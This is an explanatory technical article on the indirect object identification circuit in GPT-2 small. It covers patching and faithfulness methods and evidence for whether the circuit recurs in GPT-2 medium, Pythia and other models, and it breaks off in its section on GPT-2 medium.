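# Does the GPT-2 small circuit for indirect object identification recur in GPT-2 medium, Pythia and Llama-class models?

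## What does the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small do?

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing a sentence with whichever of two names appears only once. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", an English reader expects "Mary". GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, also predicts "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains much of how it does so. The paper traces the behaviour to 26 attention heads, which copy information from one word's position to another's, and sorts them into seven classes by function. Together these heads form a circuit, a small part of a model's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on one task.

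The result became a standard test case in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, describes IOI as the most-replicated task in the circuit-discovery literature and still uses the published classes of heads to check whether six automatic search methods find the right components. But those classes describe only the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. To look for the same circuit in another model, researchers need to separate the algorithm from the particular heads that carry it out.

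### The task and its score

Four positions in the prompt have standard labels:

> When Mary (IO) and John (S1) went to the store, John (S2) gave a drink to (END)

IO is the indirect object, the name mentioned once. S1 and S2 are the first and second mentions of the repeated name, the subject of the second clause. END is the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts what comes next. (A token is the unit of text a model reads, a word or a piece of one. Wang and colleagues used only names that make up a single token.)

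At END, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the score of the IO name minus the score of the repeated name, so it is positive when the model scores the correct name higher. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the interpretability library TransformerLens, reports the scores for a close variant of the prompt, in which John's name comes first and the gift is a bottle of milk. "Mary" gets 18.09 and "John" 15.35, a difference of 2.74, which makes "Mary" about 15 times as probable as "John" (70% against 4.5%).

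Wang and colleagues averaged their results over 100,000 prompts, which they built from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. The repeated name came first in some prompts and second in others. The mean logit difference was 3.56, and the model scored the IO name above the repeated name 99.3% of the time. The mean probability of the IO name was only 49%, because words such as "the" and "them" can also follow "to". The logit difference compares only the two names, so a circuit that explains it need not explain why the model predicts a name at all.

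### How information moves through the model

GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each contains 12 attention heads and one MLP, a small network that processes every token position separately. The residual stream, a vector of 768 numbers at each token position, runs through all the layers. It begins as the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its place in the text. Every head and every MLP reads from the stream and adds its output back to it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at END into logits. Since that vector is a sum, researchers can split the logit difference into a share for each head, with a small error from a normalising step.

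Heads are the only components that move information between positions, so they must do the work of getting "Mary" from the start of the sentence to the end. A head has two parts. As Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, explain, queries and keys control which earlier tokens the head attends to, while values and outputs control what information it moves from them. In symbols, if $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$, a head computes

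$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\,(x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j .$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ compares a query from the current position with a key from each position up to and including it, and the resulting attention weights $A_{ij}$ sum to one. The matrix $W_{OV}$ turns the residual stream at the attended position into the vector that the head writes. An earlier head can therefore influence a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values, and the IOI circuit uses all three routes.

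Researchers write 9.9 for head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

### Ablation, activation patching and path patching

Attention weights show where a head takes its information from, but not whether the model's answer depends on that head. Researchers test this by changing the head's output and measuring the effect on the answer.

The bluntest method is ablation, which replaces a component's output with an uninformative value and leaves the rest of the model running. Zero is the simplest value, but later components may rely on a head's usual level of output, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. They instead used the component's average output over prompts with the same template and three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Simon gave a drink to". An average over ordinary IOI prompts would still carry the information that a name occurs twice, which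 is part of what the circuit has to work out. Using three different names removes that information while keeping the grammar of the sentence.

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a run on one specific prompt. Here the clean prompt is the worked example, and the corrupted prompt changes one word to give "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the right answer. One runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations. Then one runs it on the corrupted prompt again, overwriting one activation with its stored clean value and letting the later layers recompute. The result is measured as the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". On eight such prompts, TransformerLens reports a difference of 3.55 for the clean runs and −3.55 for the corrupted ones. A patch that moves the result from −3.55 to 0 has recovered half of the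 behaviour.

This identifies components that matter but not how they connect, because a patched head affects everything after it. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, restricts the change to the route from one component, the sender, to a chosen later one, the receiver. It works on the original prompt and its three-name counterpart:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store all activations.
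2. Run the original prompt again with every head frozen at its stored value, except the sender, which gets its value from the three-name prompt. The MLPs recompute. Record what the receiver would now compute.
3. Run the original prompt once more with only the receiver set to the recorded value, and let everything after it recompute.

If the logit difference falls, the route from sender to receiver carried information the model uses for the task. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts. They started with the logits as the receiver and found the heads that act on them directly. They then made those heads the next receivers and worked backwards in this way to the start of the model.

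### The circuit on the worked prompt

"Interpretability in the Wild" concludes that the circuit finds all the names in the prompt, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains.

The first relevant step happens at "went", the token just after S1, before "John" appears a second time. Previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend one position back and write into the residual stream at "went" that the preceding token was "John".

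At S2, the second "John", duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to S1, the first "John". Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 detect the repeat indirectly. They match the current token against the information that the previous-token heads left at "went", and attend there. Induction heads normally help continue repeated sequences: after one "John went", they raise the score of "went" following the next "John". In this circuit, their output instead signals that "John" is a repeat and acts as a pointer to the first one's position. One guess, from the TransformerLens tutorial, is that the model already had induction heads for their usual purpose and that training repurposed them. Wang and colleagues did not establish how the output encodes the pointer.

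These early heads behave the same way on text unrelated to names. On repeated sequences of random tokens, 2.2 and 4.11 had the two highest scores of all 144 heads for attending to the previous token, 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction. Three other heads in these classes, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, have less distinct attention patterns.

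The S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 copy the information that the early heads wrote at S2 to END, where the model uses it. They attend from END to S2 with an average weight of 0.51. The TransformerLens tutorial shows this transfer with activation patching. Restoring the clean residual stream at S2 in the early layers recovers nearly all of the behaviour, but after layers 7 and 8, one has to restore it at END instead.

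The output of the S-inhibition heads at END enters the queries of the name mover heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which attend from END to names and raise the score of whichever name they attend to. On IOI prompts, their average attention weight on the IO name is 0.59. When Wang and colleagues path-patched the four S-inhibition heads, the name movers' attention shifted from "Mary" towards the first "John". They also passed name tokens through each name mover's output matrix, and in over 95% of 1,000 samples the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens, compared with under 20% for an average head. A name mover will therefore copy "John" as readily as "Mary", and which one it copies depends on the S-inhibition heads.

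### Negative and backup name movers

Two late heads, the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to the IO name but lower its score. With both ablated, the circuit's logit difference is 4.07, higher than the intact model's 3.56. Wang and colleagues speculated that such heads limit the model's confidence in case it is wrong.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later explained what head 10.7 does in general. When earlier layers predict a token that occurs in the text, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the token's score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it lowers the score of a second "love", which leaves more probability for "war". When they removed everything else the head does, 76.9% of its effect on ordinary web text remained. On IOI prompts, the name movers supply the prediction and 10.7 suppresses part of it. Why training produces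 such heads is still unknown. Removing 10.7's direct effect shifted the model from overconfident to underconfident, which fits the hedging idea, though the paper notes that this could be incidental.

Wang and colleagues did not expect to find the eight backup name movers. To check that they had found every head that copies names, they ablated all three name movers at once, and the logit difference dropped by only 5% because other late heads had taken over. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like ordinary name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to IO and S1 and copy both, 11.2 favours S1, and 9.7 attends to S2 and lowers that name's score. The backup class consists of the heads outside the other classes whose effect after the ablation exceeded 2%, a cut-off that Wang and colleagues call arbitrary.

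The compensation occurs even when only one head is ablated. In the TransformerLens tutorial, head 9.9 contributes 2.99 of a logit difference of 3.55, so ablating it should leave about 0.57, but it left 2.92. The backup head 10.10 accounts for about 0.8 of the recovery. The negative head 10.7 accounts for about 1, because it has less of a prediction to suppress and so lowers the logit difference less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of this self-repair, which also occurs in larger models, to the two negative heads. The backup heads compensate differently, by attending more to a name when the name movers are no longer copying it. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, might cause the redundancy, but they did not test this.

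The full list of 26 heads, with the role of each class on the worked prompt:

| Class | Heads | Attends from → to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" → S1 | Records that "John" came before "went" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 → S1 | Signals that "John" is a repeat, and where the first one stood |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 → "went" | Same signal, by way of the previous-token heads |
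| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END → S2 | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END → IO | Raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END → IO | Lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END → names (varies) | Most copy names once the name movers are gone |

### "Avoid John" or "avoid the second name"?

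The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from "John" wherever it appears (a token signal) or away from the second name, whatever it is (a position signal). Both signals lead to "Mary" on the worked prompt, so Wang and colleagues built prompts that separate them and patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from those prompts into runs on the original prompt.

"When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" keeps "John" as the repeated name but puts it first, which inverts the position signal and leaves the token signal alone. Replacing both names with random ones preserves the position signal and leaves a token signal that has no bearing on Mary or John. "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" inverts both. Combining these changes gives six cases, with the following logit differences:

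| Token signal | Position signal as in the original | Position signal inverted |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Where the signals conflict, position outweighs token. With the right position and the wrong token, "Mary" stays ahead by 1.77. With the right token and the wrong position, "John" moves ahead by 0.99. Wang and colleagues found that a simple sum fits the six cases with a mean error of 7% of the original logit difference:

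$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok},$$

where each $S$ is 1 for an original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $S_{tok}$ is 0 for a random name. Position carries more than twice the weight.

The position signal comes from the early duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching these heads from prompts with altered positions produced at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching them from prompts with a different repeated name in the same place produced less than 8%. The token signal must therefore reach the S-inhibition heads some other way, presumably from the word "John" at S2, which they attend to.

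*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found evidence that "position" here means whether the repeated name first stood before or after the word "and". Wang and colleagues had expected it to be mostly the distance from S2 back to S1. The later paper used sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's output into many separate directions, few of them active at a time, that people can try to interpret one by one. Three directions in layer 5 mattered for the task, and all three responded to which side of "and" the repeated name had been on. Two patching experiments on the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2 support this. The first used prompts with new names and extra text at the start and between S1 and S2, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and"; it preserved 93% of the logit difference. The second changed only "and" to "alongside", and preserved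 just 43%.

Merullo and colleagues controlled the signal directly. They extracted a single direction from the weights of S-inhibition head 8.10 that feeds strongly into the queries of name mover 9.9, and replaced 8.10's whole output with a multiple of it. Scaling the direction one way made 9.9 avoid the first name, and scaling it the other way made 9.9 avoid the second, regardless of which was correct. The replacement vector contained no information about the prompt, so this part of the mechanism works without information about which names are involved.

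### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

Faithfulness is the share of the full model's task performance that a circuit keeps when everything outside it is ablated. Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads outside the circuit, and also the circuit's own heads at token positions where they have no role. This left only 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. The logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, which gives a faithfulness of 87%. They left the MLPs intact, although the MLPs also contribute to the task. Ablating any one MLP except the first did little harm, but ablating all of those after the first brought the logit difference to −1.1.

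A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers or the less clear-cut early heads, also came within 0.1 of the full model, so a good faithfulness score does not single out the 26-head circuit. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. Removing the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and the model $M$ should leave the two performing alike, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small, where $F$ is the mean logit difference. The 13-head circuit fails when $K$ is a whole class of heads or a random set, because the model has spare heads that the circuit lacks. The 26-head circuit passes in both cases. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the sets that produced the largest gaps, adding one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, which means the circuit still leaves out something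 that contributes to the task. These sets mixed heads from different classes (one consisted of 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2) and had no evident interpretation.

Their minimality test checks whether removing each head in the circuit makes a difference in at least one setting. All 26 heads passed, with effects of at least 1% of the original logit difference, but the effects vary widely. With all four S-inhibition heads ablated, the circuit's logit difference is 0.24, and restoring head 8.10 raises it to 1.01. Restoring backup head 9.0 or 11.9 in its own test adds 0.04.

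If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating the correct name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away. The model then scored the wrong name higher on 23.4% of prompts, against 0.7% normally and 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead. The three-step algorithm doesn't explain how the model still got the other three quarters right, since it would discard both names.

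Later work found that the 87% figure depends on how it is measured. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the measurement with small changes of method. Ablating connections between heads instead of whole heads pushed the median well over 100%, while ablating at every token position lowered the score. The score was also higher on prompts with the repeated name first, and it varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, examined a version of the circuit defined by its connections. It failed all three of their strict statistical tests: whether it performs as well as the model, whether removing it completely removes the ability, and whether it has no unnecessary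 parts. It was still significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections.

Shi and colleagues could also delete about 20% of the circuit's connections with little loss. Given this and the uneven minimality scores, it is better to look in other models for the main chain, from the early heads through S-inhibition to the name movers, than for the complete list of heads. A model with no counterpart to heads 9.0 or 11.9 would lack very little of what GPT-2 small uses.

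## How can one tell that a head in another model plays the same role?

Heads in different models cannot be matched by number, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary and separately trained models share no weights. Head 9.9 in another model is no more likely to be a name mover than any other head in its layer, so researchers have to identify roles from what the heads do. They also have to decide what "the circuit recurs" means, since it can be any of three claims, each needing its own evidence.

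The loosest claim is that another model uses the same algorithm, which finds the repeated name, steers later attention away from it and copies the remaining name. One can test this by changing information partway through the model and checking whether the output changes as predicted. For example, if patching in an inverted position signal makes a model give "John" a higher probability than the other name, the model uses such a signal, whichever components carry it.

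A stronger claim is that the model has the same head roles. To support it, a researcher has to show both that a head behaves like, say, a name mover and that the model's answer depends on that head. Many models have induction heads, so finding one does not show that it takes part in IOI.

The hardest claim to establish is that the roles connect in the same way. Duplicate-token and induction heads must write what the S-inhibition heads read, and the S-inhibition heads must act on the queries of the name movers. Testing this requires path patching, or an estimate of each connection's importance that takes less compute.

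A model can use the same algorithm as GPT-2 small without having heads that play the same roles. For example, it could detect the repeated name in its MLPs and have no duplicate-token heads.

### Scores for single heads

The copy score measures whether a head writes the name it attends to. It is the test that Wang and colleagues ran on the name movers, expressed as the share of names that come out among their own five highest logits:

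$$\text{copy score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,t_n \in \mathrm{top}_5\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(W_{OV}\,x_n)\big)\big],$$

where $x_n$ is the residual stream at name $t_n$ just after the first MLP, LN is the final normalising step and $W_U$ is the matrix that produces logits. Flipping the sign of $W_{OV}$ gives a negative copy score, for heads that lower a name instead of raising it. GPT-2 small's negative name movers score 98% on this, against 12% for an average head. Neither score depends on where the head attends in a real sentence.

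For the early heads, the tests use attention alone, on 100 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. With $T$ for the length of the sequence and $A_{ij}$ for the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, each score is an average over positions:

| Score | Average of | In "A B C A B C", attention from the second "B" to |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | $A_{i,\,i-1}$ | the second "A" |
| Duplicate-token | $A_{i,\,i-T}$ | the first "B" |
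| Induction | $A_{i,\,i-T+1}$ | the first "C" |

As usually defined, an induction head must also raise the score of the token it attends to, but one that serves only as a pointer, as in the IOI circuit, might not need to.

Copy suppression is harder to score, because it depends on what the model is about to predict. McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that removes everything a head does except copy suppression. At each position, it keeps only what the head reads from the 5% of earlier tokens with the highest predicted probability of coming next, and replaces the rest with averages. Of the head's output, it keeps only the part that lowers the score of the attended token itself. The copy-suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA) score is then

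$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{CSPA}}}{D_{\text{MA}}}.$$

Each $D$ is a KL divergence, which measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the intact model's. $D_{\text{CSPA}}$ is the divergence under the special ablation, and $D_{\text{MA}}$ is the divergence when the average replaces the head's whole direct effect on the output. A score of 1 would mean that copy suppression explains everything the head does. Head 10.7 scores 76.9% with both restrictions, 81.1% with only the output restriction, and 95.2% with only the attention restriction. McDougall and colleagues averaged over ordinary web text, so the score describes what a head does in general, not its role in IOI.

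Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, used attention on the IOI prompts themselves. If $a_{IO}$, $a_{S1}$ and $a_{S2}$ are a head's average attention weights from END to the three name positions, the two selectivity ratios are

$$\text{nm\_sel} = \frac{a_{IO}}{\max(a_{S1}, a_{S2})}, \qquad \text{subj\_sel} = \frac{\max(a_{S1}, a_{S2})}{\max(a_{IO}, \varepsilon)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high nm_sel marks a possible name mover. For a possible S-inhibition head, Xu required a subj_sel of at least 2 and an attention weight of at least 0.1 on one of the subject positions. Without that minimum, a head that spends nearly all its attention on the first token of the text, as a large share of heads in these models do, could pass with weights of 0.004 and 0.001.

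However, attention to S2 is weak evidence for S-inhibition, because S-inhibition is an effect on other heads. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) ran a causal test on Pythia, a family of open models that share their training data and differ in size. They ablated the position signal in a candidate head's output and kept the token signal. The head counted as an S-inhibition head only if the ablation reduced the logit difference by way of the name movers and made the name movers attend less to IO and more to the repeated name.

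### An invented example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a larger model has a mean logit difference of 3.60, and that its head 14.2 attends from END with weight 0.60 to IO, 0.06 to S1 and 0.04 to S2. Its nm_sel is 0.60/0.06 = 10, so by attention it looks like a clear name mover. But when a researcher runs 1,000 names through the head's output matrix, only 40 appear among their own top five output tokens. This gives a copy score of 4%, so the head attends to a name such as "Mary" but rarely copies it.

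The negative copy score helps identify what head 14.2 writes. If the score is 97%, the head is a negative name mover, which has the same attention pattern as a name mover but the opposite effect. If it is 5%, the head moves some other information from the name, perhaps its gender or its position in the sentence, and belongs in neither class.

The researcher then path-patches the head's direct route to the logits, and the logit difference falls only from 3.60 to 3.58, so the head's output has almost no direct effect on this task. Head 14.2 could still act through a later head, and testing that would take another round of path patching.

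Another head might fail for the opposite reason, with a copy score of 96% but almost no attention to names, which means it can copy names but doesn't on these prompts. Such a head is worth testing again after ablating the main name movers, because GPT-2 small has backup name movers that start copying when the main ones are ablated.

Real models also contain heads that pass one test and fail another. In Pythia 1B, Xu found a group of heads that attend strongly to IO, and ablating them slightly improved the model's accuracy.

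### How much of the effect do the known roles carry?

Tigges and colleagues combined scores with causal effects to compare whole circuits. They path-patched every head's direct route to the logits and labelled a head a name mover if its copy score was above 10%, or a copy suppression head if its CSPA score was. Next they made the name movers the receivers and looked for S-inhibition heads with the three-part test. Last, they made the S-inhibition heads the receivers and looked for heads with above-average induction or duplicate-token scores. At each of these steps they computed the share of the effect that came from the heads they could label:

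$$R = \frac{\sum_{h \in \text{labelled}} |e_h|}{\sum_{h \in \text{all}} |e_h|},$$

where $e_h$ is the effect on the logit difference of patching head $h$'s route to the receiver.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two name movers have direct effects of 1.2 and 0.9, a copy suppression head has 0.5, and all the unlabelled heads together have 0.4. Then $R$ = 2.6/3.0, or 87%. If a model began to solve the task with unfamiliar kinds of heads, $R$ would drop. On the Pythia models, $R$ generally stayed above 50%.

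The ratio depends on how heads are labeled, and some of the thresholds are low. A head needs a copy score of only 10% to count as a name mover, while the name movers of GPT-2 small score above 95%. Tigges and colleagues accept that such thresholds can be arbitrary, but argue that applying the same ones throughout still makes models and training stages comparable. The ratio can also hide a missing role, because induction heads and duplicate-token heads count together at the last step. A model with only induction heads can therefore score as high as one with both, and Pythia 160M does lack duplicate-token heads.

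A simpler causal check is to ablate a whole group of candidate heads and see whether the model fails. The difficulty is that removing almost any group of heads does some damage. Xu therefore compared each group with a matched-random control: the same number of heads, drawn at random from the same layers, with no overlap. The result is a ratio of the two changes in accuracy,

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|\Delta_{\text{candidates}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{random}}|}.$$

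Comparing candidate heads with random heads takes more than one random draw. When Xu ablated five S-inhibition candidates in OLMo 1B, an open model with different training data, accuracy fell by 32 points. Ablating the first random set happened to raise accuracy by 5 points, which made the candidates look infinitely more specific than chance. Over ten draws, ablating random sets lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average, so the candidates' effect was 4.8 times as large. The control is also weak in the first two layers, where nearly every head matters. On a different task, ablating the candidates in OLMo lowered accuracy by 81 points, and ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 58.

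### Finding the connections

To establish that two models share connections, researchers first have to find the important ones. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components, according to Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, and patching them one at a time becomes too slow as models grow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, it multiplies the change that patching would make by the slope of the model's loss with respect to $v$'s input:

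$$\text{EAP}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L(s).$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, $s$ is the clean prompt, and the loss $L$ is minus the logit difference. Two forward passes and one backward pass give a score for every connection in the model.

A slope at a single point can mislead. If the loss is flat around the clean prompt but rises further along the way to the corrupted one, EAP gives the connection a score near zero even though patching it would do harm. Hanna and colleagues therefore averaged the slope over $m$ blends of the two prompts, a technique called integrated gradients:

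$$\text{EAP-IG}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right),$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. They used five blends. Tigges and colleagues applied this method to Pythia and searched for the smallest set of connections, up to 5% of the total, that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

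On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG and plain EAP both found most of the components in the reference circuits, but the EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as the EAP circuits, and more faithful on many tasks. Hanna and colleagues conclude that overlap with a reference circuit is no substitute for faithfulness. The IOI circuit is a chain, so a candidate circuit could contain nearly all the right heads and still fail because one link is missing.

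The opposite mistake is to infer a different mechanism from different connections. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task of continuing a repeated sequence, varying how common the tokens were and running each extraction three times. The circuits differed, even between runs on equally common tokens. But connections found with one set of tokens also worked on the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that use different components, and their method detected the difference.

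Their task was simpler than IOI, and they could run each circuit on every kind of token because all the circuits belonged to one model. Nobody can run a set of GPT-2 connections inside Pythia, so a list of connections is useful for comparing models mainly after each head is replaced by its role. One can then check whether S-inhibition heads feed name movers in both models.

### Prompts on which the stated algorithm should fail

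In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that the three claims do not always hold together, even within GPT-2 small. Their DoubleIO prompts repeat the correct name in an added remark, such as "Mary was happy", just before John gives away the drink. The TripleIO prompts add a second remark, such as "Mary sat on a bench".

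Wang and colleagues had tried prompts like DoubleIO, which leave their algorithm with no name to output, on the full model but not on the circuit. On TripleIO prompts, a rule that discards only the most repeated name would answer "John". Nainani and colleagues ran the full model and the 26-head circuit on 200 prompts of each kind:

| Prompts | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, 26-head circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
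|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The model does worse with each added "Mary", though it still gives the right name the higher logit on about 89% of DoubleIO prompts. A faithful circuit would get worse along with the model, but this one barely does, and on TripleIO prompts its logit difference is more than twice the model's.

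The cause is the way researchers test circuits. They ablate everything outside the circuit, and in the published circuit the duplicate-token heads are active only at S2, the second "John". The test therefore ablates these heads at the second "Mary", which removes the evidence that "Mary" is a repeat, so the circuit suppresses "John" every time. Nainani and colleagues call this behavior S2 Hacking, and it does not occur in the full model.

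They traced the effect with two ratios:

$$\text{confidence ratio} = \frac{\text{attention to the correct token}}{\text{attention to the incorrect token}}, \qquad \text{functional faithfulness} = \frac{\text{attention in the circuit}}{\text{attention in the model}}.$$

For an S-inhibition head, the correct token is S2, the second "John", because attending there suppresses "John" as the answer. S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about evenly between the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, so its confidence ratio is near 1, but in the circuit the ratio is above 2. The ratio is also higher in the circuit for duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 5.9. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 strongly favour the second "John" even in the full model, which may be why the full model still usually gets the answer right.

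Nainani and colleagues then searched for the circuits the model uses on the new prompts and found all 26 original heads in them. The DoubleIO circuit has 10 more connections than the original 110, and the TripleIO circuit has 20 more, all running from the extra mentions of "Mary" into the early heads. These circuits reach about 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference. Starting the search from the original circuit favours overlap, but path patching found no other important heads.

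The heads kept their roles when the prompt changed, but the circuit gained connections, and "discard repeated names" is wrong as a general description of the rule. How the model chooses between two repeated names is still largely unexplained. Name order affects the choice. The model does better when the indirect object (IO) comes first, and previous-token head 2.2 mostly attends to whichever name came first. In other models too, a circuit's success on standard prompts therefore does not establish which algorithm it implements. Prompts with a repeated IO name are a better test, provided that the full model is tested on them as well as the circuit.

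### How faithfulness scores depend on the method

S2 Hacking is one case of a wider problem. Miller and colleagues list six choices behind every ablation experiment: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or connections, what value to insert, at which token positions to insert it, whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. No two of the seven well-known studies they compared had made the same choices.

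Several of these choices changed the IOI circuit's faithfulness score. Inserting activations from a single three-name prompt gave a lower score than inserting averages, and averaging over more prompts raised it. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across prompts before taking the ratio of circuit to model, but taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives much higher percentages. For example, if the model's logit differences on two prompts were 4.0 and 0.5 and the circuit's were 3.0 and 1.5, the first method would give 100%, because both pairs add up to 4.5. The second would average 75% and 300%, giving about 188%.

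The inserted value also helps to define the task. An average over three-name prompts still carries the information that a name should come next, so the circuit doesn't need the components that compute this. Zeros remove that information, so a circuit that still works with them must include those components. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on tiny transformers compiled from written code, whose true algorithm is therefore known. In one of them, a certain connection carries only the positions of the tokens. It belongs to the correct circuit when the inserted values are zeros, but not when they are activations from another prompt, because the positions there are the same.

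The choice of corrupted prompt matters just as much when the score has the form that Hanna and colleagues use,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'},$$

with $m$ for the circuit's performance and $b$ and $b'$ for the full model's on clean and corrupted prompts. Hanna and colleagues corrupt a prompt by changing the second "John" to a third name, which leaves the two original names about equally likely and $b'$ near 0. A circuit with no preference between the names then scores about 0%. If the corrupted prompt has "Mary" as the giver instead, $b'$ is about as negative as $b$ is positive, and the same circuit scores 50%. A score of 80% would require 80% of the model's logit difference in the first case and only 60% in the second. The 87% for GPT-2 small and the 80% threshold for Pythia are therefore not points on one scale.

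Later work adds to these warnings. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that accuracy can be up to 85 percentage points higher when a test keeps all the outgoing connections of a circuit's components instead of only those the search selected. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that activation patching made good scores much easier to reach than mean ablation did, but produced circuits that were less satisfying to interpret. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) relied on zero ablation and repeated its main experiments with averages because zero is an arbitrary value.

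Different performance measures can also give conflicting results. In OLMoE, a relative of OLMo that activates only part of its network for each token, Xu found that ablating the S-inhibition candidates left the rate of correct top predictions unchanged but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. Baseline performance can also differ between studies. Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the correct name on only 57% of prompts, while Wang and colleagues report 99.3%. Both used sentences of the same form, so the gap probably comes from the set-up rather than the model.

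Faithfulness measures how much performance a circuit can support, but not how much the intact model depends on that circuit, as *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out. That dependence matters for any claim about roles. The paper adds a necessity score, called "kill", which reaches 1 when removing the circuit does as much damage as patching all the components under study. The three name movers of GPT-2 small would score low on such a measure, since ablating all of them reduces the logit difference by only 5%. Researchers who ablated an unfamiliar model's name movers and saw a similarly small drop might wrongly conclude that the model has none.

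## Does the circuit recur in GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo?

The main chain of the circuit recurs in GPT-2 medium, where path patching has identified both the heads and the connections between them. The evidence for GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo is less direct, because the experiments on these models did not trace which heads feed into which others. Both models do contain heads that carry the same kinds of information as the name movers and S-inhibition heads, and changing that information can make the models prefer the wrong name.

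### Tracing the circuit in GPT-2 medium

GPT-2 medium has 384 attention heads (24 layers of 16), compared with 144 in GPT-2 small. OpenAI trained both models on the same collection of web pages, so a match between them shows that the circuit recurs in a larger network after a new training run, but not that it recurs when the training data is different.

Wang and colleagues did a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium. As in GPT-2 small, only a few heads affected the logits directly, but not all of them attended to the two names, which suggested that their behavior was more complicated than that of name movers.

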